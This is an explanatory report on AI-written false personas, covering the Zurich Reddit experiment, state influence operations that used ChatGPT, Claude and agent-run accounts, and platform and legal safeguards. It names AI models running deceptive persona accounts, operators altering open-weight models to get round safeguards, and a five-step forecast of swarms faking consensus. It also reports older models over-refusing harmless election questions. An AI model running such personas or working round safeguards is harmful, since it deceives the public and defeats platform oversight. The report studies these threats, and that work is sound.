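The university's ethics committee reviewed the project in 2024 and called this part of it "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. The advice was not binding, and the researchers did not follow the platform's rules. After the moderators complained, the university issued the lead researcher a formal warning but described the risks as minimal and declined to block publication. After the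 public reaction, it announced an investigation and a stricter review process, which would include consulting online communities before future experiments.

Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the study "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said the company was sending formal legal demands to the university and the researchers. Reddit also banned the accounts. Research Live reports that the researchers apologised, decided not to publish their results and permanently stopped using the data. The extended abstract is still available because Retraction Watch kept a copy. Without a full paper, though, outside researchers can't resolve the questions about missing posts and the human baseline.

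### Field studies and survey experiments

The Zurich study tested persuasion in more natural conditions than survey experiments do. The people who gave deltas had chosen their own subjects, cared enough to write about them, and didn't know that anyone was studying them. The comments also had to compete with other replies. Participants in survey experiments are paid to read a message they might otherwise have scrolled past, so these experiments usually measure its effect on a guaranteed audience.

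A survey experiment can measure opinions before and after a message, include a control group and contact the same people a month later. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues did all three, so their estimate of personalization's effect is much more precise than the Zurich study's. In a survey experiment, participants can also consent, and researchers can explain any deception afterwards.

Researchers can run a field study without hiding the AI. *Truth Sleuth and Trend Bender* (2025) tested fact-checking comments on YouTube, posted from an account whose profile described it as an AI agent. YouTube removed many of the early comments, perhaps as spam, but some later ones led to debates and expressions of agreement. The study measured engagement, not changes in opinion. One user replied only "CHATGPT" with laughing emojis, which shows why the Zurich researchers feared that disclosure would affect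 people's reactions.

Disclosure may matter less for persuasion than for engagement. *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025) cites a 2025 paper by Gallegos and colleagues titled "Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects". In Salvi and colleagues' debates, participants who thought their opponent was an AI moved further towards its view. That result is only a correlation, and people may have credited an AI with arguments they already found convincing. Both findings concern whether the writer seems human. Claiming to be a particular kind of person, such as an abuse survivor, could have a different effect.

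### Isolating the effect of a false identity

None of these experiments isolates the effect of a false identity. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues varied the speaker persona but hid the persona's political party. Salvi and colleagues and Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues varied what information the model had about the reader. Many comments in the Zurich study contained false identities, but the researchers did not assign them at random, so these comments probably also differed from the others in subject and tone.

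An experiment could measure the effect of a claimed identity by showing randomly chosen readers the same argument with or without it. One group might read a case against a parking charge, and another might read the same text with "I'm a school caretaker and I park there every day" at the start. If opposition to the charge rose by four points in the first group and six in the second, compared with people who read nothing, the claimed identity would have added two points. A third version, with an equally long opening but no identity, would show whether the extra detail mattered more than the job. To separate the effect of the speaker's persona from that of audience targeting, the researchers would also have to vary whether the argument was tailored to its reader.

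Removing the identity sometimes removes the argument too, as it would if the shelter worker's experience were the only evidence in a comment. Researchers could instead attribute the experience to someone else ("a friend who works at a shelter"), which would at least show how much it matters that the commenter claims it firsthand.

An experiment could use real people's comments, with their permission, instead of invented identities, because readers who can't tell a real caretaker from an invented one will react to both in the same way. A false identity starts to matter to readers when someone exposes it, and measuring that effect would require a follow-up afterward.

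A field experiment would need many more posts than the Zurich researchers had. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two success rates, p and q, at the usual level of significance, each group needs about this many posts:

n = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

If a false identity raised the success rate from 12% to 17%, an experiment would need about 770 posts in each group to detect the difference, nearly five times as many as each condition had in the Zurich study. Running such an experiment in secret would repeat the deception that the moderators objected to, on a larger scale. A survey experiment with consenting participants could answer most of the question without that deception.

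## Observed use in influence operations and other deception

Investigators of real influence operations can usually count only views, followers, shares and press coverage, because nobody randomly assigns readers to groups or asks for their opinions before and after they see the material. Many investigators sum up the result on the six-category Breakout Scale, which rates how far material spreads, not whether anyone believes it. In Category 1, an operation stays on one platform and real people hardly pick up its material. In Category 3, it uses several platforms and shows some signs of reaching genuine audiences.

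The first known operations to use language models scored low. In 2024, OpenAI described several networks that had used its models. The Decoder reported that a Russian network known as Bad Grammar posted political comments on Telegram, and that some networks replied to their own posts to make them look popular. None scored above Category 2. A later Iranian operation, STORM-2035, posted tweets from accounts that posed as Latinos. OpenAI found that a typical tweet got 150–350 views and no likes, shares or comments, and rated the operation Category 1.

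Some operations exposed in 2026 reached further, but mostly by other means than comments.

### Seven journalists who did not exist

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* exposed an Iranian operation it called Bogus Bylines. The operators invented seven freelance journalists, most of them supposedly American, and pitched articles in their names to news sites. According to Mina's *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (2026), the operators gave ChatGPT drafts in English, asked how well these met a publication's guidelines, approved the revisions and requested a covering email to the editor. They also had ChatGPT write a professional biography for one of the journalists, "Michael Harrison".

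A professional history mattered more for these personas than a distinctive voice. An opinion column can sound polished without arousing suspicion, so the assistant's polished style was less of a handicap than it would be on Reddit. An editor who searched for Harrison's name could find earlier articles, a biography and matching social-media profiles.

A column by another of the seven, "Ervin B. Hoskins", appeared in the Port St. Joe Star, a weekly newspaper in Florida. The publisher had received it from PeaceVoice, an organisation that had supplied the paper with articles for years, and did not check who Hoskins was. PeaceVoice said it had not known about the deception either.

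OpenAI found almost 100 such articles in about a dozen outlets. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), one of the outlets had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. Follower counts don't show how many people read the articles, which often drew few comments or reactions. The same operators also generated batches of social-media comments in English and Persian, which got relatively few likes, views or replies. They evidently did better by placing articles in outlets that already had an audience than by trying to attract one with comments.

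The other operation in the report was Russian and worked in Latin America. Its operators invented "Mia Clark", the supposed head of a think tank called the Social Research Center. The centre recruited local people, who wrote most of its published research and apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The operators used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for fake recordings. In one recording, released during protests in Bolivia, a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government denied this.

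OpenAI rated the Russian operation 5 out of 6 and the Iranian one 4, according to Johnson (2026) in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*. Few earlier cases had scored above 2. But the score of 5 is weak evidence about persona prompts, because the operation also relied heavily on forged recordings and unwitting staff. Similarly, a government denial shows only that officials thought the claim worth answering.

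### An institute with borrowed names

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, which claimed to be a community of experts based in Israel. Its website listed famous academics such as Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky, as well as at least three current and former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. None of the three had heard of the institute, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*.

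OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to experts on the site and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, sometimes under the wrong name. The site credited one article on migration to an Australian professor of food science, perhaps because one of the real authors had a similar name. A name, a photograph and a stolen article were enough to make the institute look respectable, so the operators did not need to imitate how these people wrote.

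The operators used ChatGPT mainly for social-media posts and replies that promoted the institute. Some of the accounts carried its name, and others seemed to belong to ordinary people who shared its articles. The operators told ChatGPT to remove any linguistic clues that they were Russian, which amounts to a very simple speaker persona of someone who is not Russian.

Their other text was less careful. The profile of a Telegram channel that posed as an American outlet offered "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy". An article on the institute's website, which OpenAI's models had not written, called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition "the Svetofor coalition", using the word for a traffic light in several Slavic languages.

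The promotional posts typically got few views, although the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000–20,000 followers each. The institute disputed press coverage of OpenAI's findings but did not address a denial by UNICEF, the UN children's agency, which the website still listed as a partner. Meta removed related accounts from Facebook and Instagram, and also found that the operators had tried to place fake papers by invented authors on real academic sites.

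| Operation | What the false identities did | Measured reach | OpenAI's rating, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| STORM-2035 (Iran) | Posed as Latinos on X | 150–350 views for a typical tweet | 1 |
| Burke Institute (Russia) | Promoted a false institute as its staff or as ordinary users | Few views for posts, but 10,000–20,000 followers for a typical Telegram channel | Low 3 |
| Bogus Bylines (Iran) | Pitched articles as freelance journalists | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets | 4 |
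| Social Research Center (Russia) | Ran a think tank with real employees | Fact-checks and official denials | 5 |

In this small set, the ratings rise as operators rely less on comments from supposed members of the public. A new account has to build the audience that a newspaper already has. But the more successful operations probably also had more money and staff, so the table can't show that the choice of persona made them more successful.

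### When agents run the accounts

People ran all four of these operations and used a model for some of the writing. In September 2026, The New York Times reported on campaigns in which AI agents, programs that carry out a task without constant prompting, ran the accounts themselves (summarised in The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse*, 2026). US intelligence agencies and outside experts traced the campaigns to state-backed groups in China and Iran and to two private Israeli firms. The operators built their agents on Chinese open-weight models and altered them to get around safeguards.

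The agents opened accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and posted false information about politics and current events. US officials said this was one of the first times that agents built on Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign, from creating accounts to coordinating messages.

One of the Israeli firms, IntelEye, ran about 1,000 accounts with agents based on the Chinese model DeepSeek before an Israeli election. Some posts supported Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, and others opposed him. The firm's co-founder Maor Sellek denied that it runs influence campaigns and called the work defensive research into how people could misuse such models. He said the company had bought 10,000 accounts, of which only about 1,000 were operational. He also said the agents' comments were not very successful at increasing engagement.

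Posting on both sides could have been a test of the technology or an attempt to inflame an argument. Sellek's modest description of the results is plausible, given how little attention other operators' comments received, though he also had a reason to play down the results. Whatever the purpose, if the accounts were live, the people who read their comments did not know they were part of an experiment, as in the Zurich study on Reddit.

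### Personas as a product

Some companies also run false personas for paying clients. In 2025, Anthropic described one that had used Claude to run more than 100 political personas on Facebook and X. Claude wrote comments and chose when each account should comment, like or share. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but Anthropic found no sign that any of their posts had gone viral. OpenAI thought Bogus Bylines also resembled the work of a company for hire.

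Documents leaked in 2025 from GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company, describe a more ambitious system. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports that the company appeared to be using generative AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. On a podcast by Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, researchers discussed the company's "Smart Propaganda System", which collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and generates personas designed to last.

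GoLaxy's system would use the profiles to target audiences and the personas to speak to them. But the leaked papers show more about what the company was building than about what it achieved. A firm that sells influence has an incentive to exaggerate its product, even in documents it never meant to publish. The experiments on persuasion also suggest that profiling each reader would add little to the effect of a good argument.

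Companies also sell AI personas for non-political uses, such as policing and advertising. In 2025, 404 Media reported that a US company, Massive Blue, was selling police forces AI personas, including a protester and a child, for online conversations with suspects. The product had not led to any known arrests. 404 Media also reported on Doublespeed, a start-up that offers advertisers AI-generated influencers on social media. A police persona may have to stay in character for weeks to keep one suspect talking, while an advertiser's persona can succeed with a single video. The video deceives viewers by presenting a recommendation from a customer who does not exist.

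### Imitating a real person

Publicly documented cases of a model copying a particular person's writing to deceive appear to be rare. The clearest example comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). According to Mina, an operator gave Claude roughly 8,400 Telegram posts by an Iranian activist and told it to imitate his writing. The operator then used the output in conversations with people who, according to Anthropic, did not know they were dealing with an AI-assisted impersonation.

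Radio Farda, a Persian-language broadcaster, notes that Anthropic's cases include operations linked to Iranian state bodies and a network attributed to the Mojahedin-e Khalq, an exiled group that opposes the Iranian government.

The operator supplied a user history hundreds of times longer than the 29 replies that Schwager and colleagues gave their models. A history that long would contain the activist's opinions on most subjects he cared about, as well as plenty of sentences to copy. Nobody has published a comparison of the imitation with his own messages, so it is unclear how good it was. It may not have needed to be very good, because people who believe they are talking to someone they know of have little reason to study the style, and a chat message gives them little text to judge.

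An activist with thousands of public posts also differs from an ordinary private user like the caretaker, who would be harder to imitate from a few dozen comments. Most operators would gain little from imitating such a person, and those who did it would more likely have personal motives, such as harassment or fraud. A victim might report a case to a platform or the police without anyone publishing it, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that they are rare.

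### From many personas to false agreement

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) worry more about thousands of fake people who seem to agree than about any single one. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep persistent identities and memories and pursue shared aims while varying their tone and content. The agents also adapt to people's reactions in real time, need little human oversight and can work across platforms.

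They predict that such a swarm could create the appearance of public agreement in roughly this way:

1. The agents map a social network, find communities that might be receptive, and join them with suitable personas.
2. They put the same claim to each community in its own language, so that the posts do not look like copies.
3. Other agents like and repeat the claim, which makes it seem popular and may lead the platform to show it to more people.
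4. The agents measure the response, drop the versions that fail and spread the ones that work.
5. Real people see apparently unconnected strangers agreeing, and some change their own opinion to fit or repeat the claim themselves.

The last step depends on people treating the accounts as independent. Suppose a reader thinks that commuters are twice as likely to complain about a full station car park if it really is full. Ten independent complaints would multiply the odds that it is full by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If one operator wrote all ten, they should multiply the odds by at most 2, and they shouldn't change the odds at all if the operator would have written them whether or not the car park was full. A reader who can't tell that the complaints came from one operator will be far too confident that the car park is full.

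An operator needs fewer false accounts to do this in a small community. If 40 residents comment on the parking charge and 24 support it, nine false accounts are enough to create a 25 to 24 majority against it. In a discussion among 4,000 people with the same split, the operator would need 801. But residents who know one another might notice nine new members with strong views on parking.

Schroeder and colleagues argue that these harms depend largely on what platforms recommend and remove, and that people may respond by moving to smaller groups or relying more on outlets they trust. They expect platforms to step in if fake accounts drive users away, though perhaps only enough to keep people engaged.

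### Comparing the forecast with the cases

The technology for running a swarm largely exists. The campaigns reported in September 2026 used agents to create and run accounts on four platforms with little human help. Meta says AI now works inside automated systems that "produce, adapt, and distribute content with minimal human intervention". The service that Anthropic described in 2025 maintained its personas for clients over time. GoLaxy's documents describe the kind of profiling that the first step would need.

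There is much less evidence for the later steps. None of these cases includes a measurement of whether the false accounts made an opinion seem more common to readers or changed readers' own opinions. IntelEye's agents argued both sides about Netanyahu, which is the opposite of manufacturing agreement. Automatic testing of different versions on real readers is still mostly a prediction.

Varying the writing across a swarm may be harder than the forecast assumes, because Roytburg and Ippolito found that personas running on the same model tend to share its habits. An operator could use several models, but would then have to keep the personas consistent on each model. These similarities matter mainly to investigators who can compare many accounts, since ordinary readers are unlikely to notice them.

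### More output, uncertain influence

Researchers broadly agree that AI has helped propagandists produce more. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a report by the analysis company Graphika, describes cases in which AI made production faster and larger in scale. It notes that experts had instead expected AI to make influence operations more sophisticated. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines a Russia-linked propaganda site before and after it adopted generative AI. The site published more afterwards, and its articles remained about as persuasive in a survey experiment.

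DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but considers their effect on public opinion an open question. Some of the uses she mentions are closer to office work than to persuasion. For example, Iranian state propagandists used Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns and to plan the Supreme Leader's funeral. OpenAI similarly said that its two cases from October 2026 "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age".

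In 2016, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation, used human staff to run a large influence operation on Twitter. Only 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues cite this result and argue that the operation suffered because human labour was costly and slow, problems that AI could reduce. But cheaper labour would not help if the obstacle was that most people never saw the posts, or that those who did already agreed with them.

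One reply to the sceptics is that the best-hidden operations are missing from the record. Suppose 80 of 100 operations are clumsy and 20 are skilful, and investigators catch half of the clumsy ones but only 5% of the skilful ones. They would catch 40 clumsy operations and one skilful one, so skilful operations would make up about 2% of known cases but 20% of the total.

This is a good reason not to treat the known cases as typical, but it is not evidence that the unknown ones succeed. An operation that influences millions of people has to reach them, and every extra reader could expose it. Undetected success seems more plausible on a small scale, as in the Zurich study, where Reddit users did not recognise the comments as AI-written.

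Another reply is that changing opinions may be the wrong test. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) presents an interview with Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who worked on a recent study of a Russian campaign known as Storm-1516. The campaign invented stories about luxury purchases by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, and used social-media influencers to spread them to people likely to believe and repeat them.

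The researchers followed 11 of these stories on X. Each contained a word people had rarely used in connection with Zelenskyy, such as "yacht" or "Cartier", so the researchers could count the posts mentioning both him and that word before and after the story appeared. In the week after a story appeared, an average of about 8% of all posts about Zelenskyy concerned the false story. Linvill argues that this can matter even if nobody changes their mind, because politicians may mistake what people are discussing for what they believe.

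This is better evidence of an effect than counts of views or followers, because it compares the conversation before and after. But the researchers chose well-documented stories, and a story nobody repeated would probably have left little to document, so 8% may be high for a typical attempt. A count of posts with the word "yacht" also includes posts that mocked or debunked the claim. And the stories spread through influencers with existing audiences, so the result does not show that crowds of AI personas could do the same.

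Some operations don't need a wide audience for their messages. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. In one case, according to OpenAI, operators posed as Chinese immigrants, workers, students, mothers, clerks and investors in the US. Their messages encouraged a former Chinese police officer living there to talk publicly about failures of US policy. If he had done so, his followers would have heard it from someone they trusted, however few people saw the original messages.

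The same applies to harassment, where the aim may be to silence one journalist, and to false articles meant for machines. Schroeder and colleagues point to the Pravda network, a pro-Russian operation that copies articles across hundreds of websites with few human visitors. It seems intended to get false claims into the training data of language models, and personas in such material would not need to fool human readers.

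### What the published cases leave out

Most of what is known about personas in real operations comes from the companies whose models the operators used, because these companies can see prompts and drafts that a journalist or a platform would never see. OpenAI used the prompts to uncover the whole Burke Institute operation, starting from a few promotional posts. But published accounts usually describe the false identity and not the full instructions, so outsiders rarely learn whether the operators wrote a detailed persona or just asked for a post in natural English.

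Each company also sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators may use different models at different stages. If they run an open-weight model on their own computers, no AI company sees the prompts. The agent-run campaigns worked this way, so AI companies are least able to observe the operations that most resemble a swarm.

The companies choose what to publish. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel activity it has found, not typical misuse, so readers can't use them to estimate how common false personas are or how often they fail. OpenAI also has a commercial stake in American debates about AI, including those it says Chinese operators have targeted. This doesn't mean its findings are wrong, but it makes independent confirmation more valuable.

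Such confirmation has become harder to get in the United States. The government has closed the State Department's Global Engagement Center, which worked against foreign propaganda. *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* (DiResta, 2026) discusses that loss in connection with X's removal of a network of Chinese bots. Warren says his team relied on tools that count posts but don't provide the full text of most messages, which Twitter's research access once did.

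You can't tell from a count of posts who read them or what those readers already believed. The researchers who studied the 2016 operation could examine both exposure and opinions, so their finding of no detectable effect deserves weight. For the operations exposed in 2026, the published evidence is mostly views, followers, articles and official reactions, which would look much the same whether the false personas had changed a few thousand people's minds or no one's.

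## Safeguards and rules: evidence from refusal tests, platforms and law

Suppose someone gives a chat model old posts by the caretaker, who supports the parking charge, and asks for a comment against it. They then publish the result ("80 quid a month to leave my car in a puddle. lovely") from an account with his name and photograph. The model could refuse to write the comment, the forum could block or remove it, and a court could punish whoever posted it. But if the forger posted the same words under an invented name, copying the caretaker's style but not his identity, several rules that cover the first case would not apply.

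### What the model companies forbid

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation", so the comment in the caretaker's name clearly breaks them. A separate rule bans using someone's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic. It mentions images and voices, but it is unclear whether a writing style counts as a likeness. OpenAI also bans profiling people and inferring sensitive attributes. If the forger asked the model to work out the caretaker's politics from his posts, that request probably broke this rule before the model wrote anything.

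According to the policy's change log, OpenAI clarified in February 2021 that customers could not build tweet generators at all. Its present rules depend mostly on what customers do with the text they generate.

Anthropic's more specific *Usage Policy* bans fake personas that mislead people about who wrote something, how widely a view is held, or whether they are dealing with a human. The comment under an invented name would break this rule too. The policy exempts clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction. It also bans agents from impersonating anyone, private or public, without their consent. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* (2026).

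The December 2024 version of Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy bans undisclosed impersonation that is meant to deceive. It also bans passing off generated text as entirely human work in order to deceive, but allows exceptions for educational, scientific and artistic uses.

There is little public evidence of how well the companies enforce these rules against imitation. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, but that covers violations of every kind. VPN Central's *Anthropic Privacy Policy Adds Age and Identity Verification Language for Claude Users* reports that Anthropic has been able to ask some consumer users for proof of identity since July 2026. The change doesn't apply to Anthropic's developer platform, which someone running many accounts would be more likely to use.

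### How often models refuse

*Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams et al., 2025) measured refusals with a set of 2,200 prompts called DisElect. Half the prompts contained false claims about voting in 50 British towns, such as a changed election date, and the other half contained claims about 50 members of Parliament (MPs), such as an arrest for drug possession. The models had to write the opening of a news article, a Twitter biography for a local resident, a tweet complaining about the news, or a reply agreeing with that tweet. All the prompts except those for news articles specified a left-wing or right-wing persona, so 1,800 of them were very simple persona prompts.

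The researchers tested 13 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to Llama 3 (2024), and did not try to get around refusals. GPT-3.5 Turbo then sorted the answers. It counted an answer as a soft refusal if the tested model wrote a response that was neutral or contrary to the request.

| Answer | Voting prompts | MP prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| Soft refusal | 21.4% | 17.5% |

Only three models (Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro) openly refused more than 10% of the prompts in either half. The soft refusals are weak evidence of caution. The five oldest models produced 83.5% of all soft refusals and incoherent answers combined, probably because they could not follow many of the instructions.

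Even the open refusals may be slightly overcounted. In a sample of 100 answers that the researchers checked by hand, 84% of those labelled as refusals really were refusals, and the labels caught 98% of the real ones. Correcting the MP figure for both errors gives:

12.4% × 0.84 / 0.98 ≈ 10.6%

The same correction lowers the voting figure to about 5.8%, though a sample of 100 allows only a rough estimate.

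These models are obsolete, so their refusal rates are mainly of historical interest, but the pattern of refusals is more useful. All three models that refused did so more often for right-wing personas than for left-wing ones, although the false claims were the same. They also refused more often when the target was a woman or a Labour MP. None of these differences affects how deceptive a tweet is, so the models seem to have reacted partly to sensitive words and names. Llama 2 and Gemma also refused to answer some harmless questions about elections from a separate set of 50.

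*Beyond Spam Bots*, a report by NATO StratCom COE, a NATO-accredited research centre, describes a harsher test than DisElect, which measures how models respond to plain requests. Researchers attacked the safeguards of eight models and found all eight vulnerable to some degree.

DisElect did not include requests to imitate a private person from their posts, but the imitation experiments provide some indirect evidence. Desai and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 imitate real Reddit users, and Trokhymovych and colleagues had two open-weight models imitate Reddit and Telegram users. Neither study set out to measure refusals, but recent models evidently do not refuse every such request. The operator who had Claude imitate an Iranian activist also got usable text.

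### Why a model can't easily tell

A novelist, a researcher and a forger could all give a model the same posts and the same instruction. So could the caretaker who wrote the posts, if he wanted help with a reply in his own voice. The comment becomes a forgery only when someone else publishes it as his, which happens after the model has written it. Williams and colleagues concede that much of the material in their test looks harmless. For example, one claim about MPs was only that they had approved a nuclear power station.

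An agent told to open an account in the caretaker's name and publish the comment there is given direct evidence of deception, which a chat model asked only to write the comment is not. Safeguards may therefore work better on agents than DisElect's results suggest, at least when a company controls the agent.

No company has that control over an open-weight model. It may come with built-in refusals, as Llama 2 and Gemma did, but whoever downloads it can alter them, and the developer has no account to close. Schwager and colleagues warn that people with modest resources could run effective imitations, because small fine-tuned models need few of a user's posts. Refusals by commercial models may still stop a casual forger who would not bother to set up another model, but they are much less of an obstacle to an organised operation, such as the agent-run campaigns reported in September 2026.

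### What the forum can check

Suppose the town forum is on Reddit. Under Reddit's content policy, users don't need to give their real names but must not impersonate anyone in a misleading way. When Reddit expanded this rule in 2020, The Independent reported that it also covered content "falsely attributed to an individual or entity" but allowed for parody. The comment in the caretaker's name breaks the rule, but the same words under an invented name probably don't, because Reddit users normally write under invented names and the rule doesn't mention style.

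A 2024 version of X's policy, Twitter's *Misleading and deceptive identities policy*, had a similar rule. An account broke the impersonation rule if it misused at least two elements of someone's identity, such as their name and image. The policy's examples did not include style.

Reddit's newer measures target automation. In 2025, the year the Zurich experiment came to light, its chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced that Reddit would need to know whether users were human. PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026) describes the detailed plan that followed on 25 March 2026. Permitted automated accounts now carry an "App" label, and Reddit continues to remove spam and harmful bots. It asks an account to prove that a human runs it only if something looks suspicious, such as how fast it posts, according to Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood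 verification methods*. Reddit may restrict accounts that fail, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. In November 2026, Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) criticised Reddit for still checking only the accounts it suspects.

None of this would stop the forged comment if a person pasted it in by hand. The account would need no label, and its owner would pass the human check because they are human. Reddit also has no general ban on AI-written posts and lets each community set its own standards, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity*. The town forum could ban such posts, as r/ChangeMyView does, but its moderators would then have to recognise an AI-written comment that is only twelve words long.

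The checks vary in what they prove. Reddit's preferred starting point is the passkey, a login key stored on a device that the owner unlocks with a fingerprint, face or PIN. Reddit acknowledges that a passkey shows only that "a human probably did something". If one resident ran nine accounts against the parking charge, all nine would correctly pass, because a human was behind each one. Exposing them would require a check that each account belonged to a different person. World ID, a biometric service Reddit has mentioned as an option, is meant to provide this, but even a perfect check of this kind could not show who wrote the posts.

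Checks based on behaviour can also mistake people for bots. Graham and Carlon (2026) point out in *On the Internet no-one knows you’re not a bot* that people also post repetitively by hand, for many reasons.

It is hard to say how well Reddit's measures work, because removal counts don't show how many fake comments remain. Volunteer moderators made more than 52% of post and comment removals in the second half of 2025, according to The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026). The same article quotes a marketer who regards the risk of suspension as "just something that we have to work around".

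Reddit has a commercial reason to remove bots, because advertisers want to reach people. Novaknown reports that advertising brought in $847 million of Reddit's $895 million revenue in the third quarter of 2026. But checks that annoy real users could drive some of them away.

*Reddit expands test of moderation tools* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Reddit is restricting access for people who are not logged in. This may make it slightly harder to collect a stranger's user history before imitating them, but it doesn't affect posts that someone has already copied.

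### The cost to anonymous speech

The school caretaker might not want the council to know what he thinks of it. If the forum required proof of legal identity, he would be harder to impersonate, but he might also stop posting. PYMNTS's *Reddit Wants Users to Prove They Are Human* notes that communities that depend on pseudonyms have long resisted compulsory identity checks.

Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026) quotes Reddit's announcement, in which Huffman said the aim was to "confirm there is a person behind the account", not to learn who that person is. He prefers outside services that don't tell Reddit the user's identity and don't learn the user's Reddit name or activity. Reddit considers government ID the least private option, but says age-verification laws in Britain, Australia and some US states may require it.

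This design is much better for anonymous users than a real-name rule, but they still have to trust that the separation works. Someone who writes about abuse or criticises an employer has more to lose from a leak than someone running fake accounts, who can abandon one and open another. Strict checks could therefore drive away some of the people anonymity is meant to protect, while only raising costs for those who run fake accounts.

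### What the law covers

Many recent laws on AI imitation deal with faces and voices, where the most visible abuses have occurred. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026), for example, describes people using xAI's Grok to undress women in photographs without their consent. Laws that cover text often have conditions that a single comment doesn't meet.

| Law | Covers text? | Does it reach the comment in the caretaker's name? |
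|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, transparency duties | Yes | The model's maker must mark the text; the forger usually has no duty to label it |
| California's bot disclosure law | Yes | Only if a bot posted it to affect a sale or an election |
| California's AI Transparency Act | No | No |
| EU and UK data protection law | Yes | Yes, starting with the collection of his posts |
| California's online impersonation offence | Yes | Only if the purpose was to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud |
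| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | Not writing style | Probably not |

The EU AI Act would not normally apply to a comment posted and read in a British town, so suppose that the caretaker lives in Ireland. The relevant duties are in Article 50, which generally took effect on 2 August 2026. One duty requires AI systems that interact directly with people to make clear that they are AI, unless this is obvious. That covers an agent that answers forum users by itself, but not a person who pastes in an AI-written comment.

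Another duty requires the makers of generative systems, including open-weight ones, to mark their output so that software can recognise it. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market until February 2027 to comply, but negotiators for the European Parliament and member states agreed in May 2026 on an earlier deadline of 2 December 2026. Marking works poorly for short comments. A hidden label in a file disappears when someone copies the words, and a watermark made from slight preferences in word choice needs far more than twelve words to show up reliably.

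Article 50 also requires disclosure of AI-written text that is published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The parking charge is such a matter, but a joke about a puddle hardly counts as informing the public. The duty doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it, or if the person using the AI does so for purely personal, non-professional purposes. It would be much easier to apply this rule to a lobbying firm that published false reports about the charge than to a spiteful neighbour.

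A California law in force since 2019 bans using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Clearly disclosing that the account is a bot is enough to comply. The law defines a bot as an account whose posts are all or nearly all automated, so it doesn't cover a comment that a person posts by hand. Even a bot's comment about the council's decision might be legal, unless the charge were on a ballot. The state's newer AI Transparency Act requires large AI companies to mark generated images, video and audio, but not text.

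Data protection law applies earlier than any of these. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its British counterpart, the caretaker's posts are personal data even though he published them himself. Anyone who collects them to build an imitation needs a legal basis, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs his own interests, and deception is very unlikely to qualify. The exemption for purely personal activity does not normally cover publication on an open forum. Stricter rules apply to inferring his politics or health. He can also object to the use of his posts and, in many cases, demand that they be erased.

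The same law can apply to a model trained on his posts. In a 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, discussed models designed to reproduce information about particular people. It said that a model fine-tuned on recordings of someone's voice to mimic it could not count as anonymous. The same reasoning should apply to a model fine-tuned to write like the caretaker, although the board's example concerned a voice. A general model trained on his posts among billions of others is a harder case.

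Laws against impersonation depend on motive. California makes it an offence to credibly impersonate a real person online without consent in order to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud someone. That can cover plain text posted in the caretaker's name, but not text in his style posted under another name. British law makes it an offence to knowingly send a false message with the intention of causing its likely audience non-trivial psychological or physical harm. A mild joke about parking would rarely qualify, but a forged abusive message might. The caretaker might also be able to sue for defamation if the forged message seriously damaged his reputation.

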